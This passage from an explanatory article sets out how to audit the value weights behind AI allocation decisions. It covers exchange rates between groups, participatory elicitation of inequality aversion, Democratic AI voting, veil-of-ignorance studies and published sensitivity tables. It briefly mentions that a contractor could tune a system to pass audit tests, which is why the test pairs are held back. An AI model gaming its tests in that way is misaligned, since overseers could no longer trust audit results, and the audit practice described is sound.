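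The finding is a good reason to test any model that compares people from different countries, but the exchange rates are less precise than they look. If two groups' curves have the same slope a, the rate is exp((gap in b) / a). With a gap of 0.5 and a slope of 0.5, one life in the favoured group equals 2.7 in the other. With the same gap and a slope of 0.1, it equals 148. If a model's preferences depend little on the number of lives, its curve is flat, so a slight preference between groups can produce a very large exchange rate.

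The rate also depends on the quantity when the slopes differ. Suppose the curve is ln(N) for one group and 0.5 × ln(N) + 1 for another. Then 10 lives in the second group equal 8.6 in the first, while 1,000 equal only 86. Saying that one life in the first group is worth twelve in the second would be about right for 1,000 lives, but for 10 lives the ratio is only about 1.2.

A short prompt about lives in Pakistan leaves out who the people are and what threatens them, so a model may make its own assumptions about poverty or need. A preference for a poorer country could then come from something like an equity weight or from a bias about nationality. To tell which, an auditor can specify the same incomes, ages and dangers in both cases and change only the country. If the preference disappears, the model was probably responding to assumed need. The auditor should then repeat the test with the agency's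 real instructions, because an answer about hypothetical lives may not predict how the model ranks housing applications.

### Letting people choose the rule

An audit can show that a system gives C a weight of 2.64, but not whether it should. Surveys can measure what weights people would choose, as they do for η. Björkegren and colleagues asked 429 Mexican residents which households should have priority and which effects mattered most, then worked out how households would be ranked under those preferences. Compared with the real programme, this ranking would have given indigenous households much higher priority. It would also have raised average consumption by a predicted 1.4 per cent and slightly reduced children's sick days and missed school.

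Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose building such preferences into each allocation. People report how much they value the items and also how much they dislike inequality. For two people, the value to person i becomes

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × (amount by which i is behind) − βᵢ × (amount by which i is ahead)

and the program maximises the sum of these values. Suppose two towns share a water supply worth 10 to the first town if it gets everything and 8 to the second. An ordinary sum gives it all to the first. If both towns have an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, the best plan gives 44 per cent to the first town and 56 per cent to the second, so that each has a value of 4.4. The ordinary total falls from 10 to 8.9, while the total that includes the towns' dislike of inequality rises from 5 to 8.9.

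Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the ordinary total grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality, however many people take part. One person can still lose a lot. Here the first town's value falls by more than half. The second town also has an incentive to exaggerate, since it could bring about the equal division by reporting an α just above 0.11, even if the first town didn't mind inequality. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to get honest reports, but a public agency would be safer using the average answer of a random sample of residents, which no single applicant can change much.

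People can also vote on a rule after seeing it in operation. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues had people play an online investment game, starting with unequal amounts of money. Players could keep their money or put it into a shared fund, and a program learned to distribute the proceeds in ways that would win votes. Its rule partly made up for the unequal starts, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority against rules designed by people. Votes give such a rule some legitimacy, but the goal of winning a majority doesn't protect people whose votes aren't needed.

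Asking people to choose before they know their own position reduces this danger. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies of this approach, with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their position were more likely to tell it to help the worst off, and more likely to keep their choice after learning how it affected them. Risk attitudes did not adequately explain the difference, although they are central to Harsanyi's version of the veil. The experiments support some priority for the worst off but don't show how much, so an agency would still need survey questions like those in Mexico to get a number.

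### Holding the system to its weights

Once an agency has chosen a rule, it should publish the weights together with the values at which the decision would change. For the three districts with an η of 1.4, the table could look like this:

| Setting | Value used | C stays first as long as it is |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity η | 1.4 | above 0.87 |
| Avoided damage per household in C | $300 | above $208 |
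| Yearly consumption per household in C | $30,000 | below about $38,900 |
| Maximum weight | none | above 1.83 |

Each row changes one setting and keeps the others fixed. A resident of B who thinks the engineers have overestimated the damage in C can see that the estimate would have to be wrong by almost a third to matter.

Residents also need evidence that the software follows the published table. The agency can write a few hundred test pairs and keep them from the contractor, who could otherwise tune the system to pass. It can then run the tests whenever anyone changes the model, the instructions or the data. If the weights recovered from these tests fall outside an agreed range, the system should stop making decisions until someone finds the cause.

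Outsiders can do some of this checking without the agency's cooperation. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) suggests that a local organisation could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and bring the results to a public hearing. The organisation would need the proposed rule and an estimate of who benefits and by how much. The estimate is usually harder to get, so an agency that runs a randomised pilot could make outside checks much easier by publishing the anonymised results.
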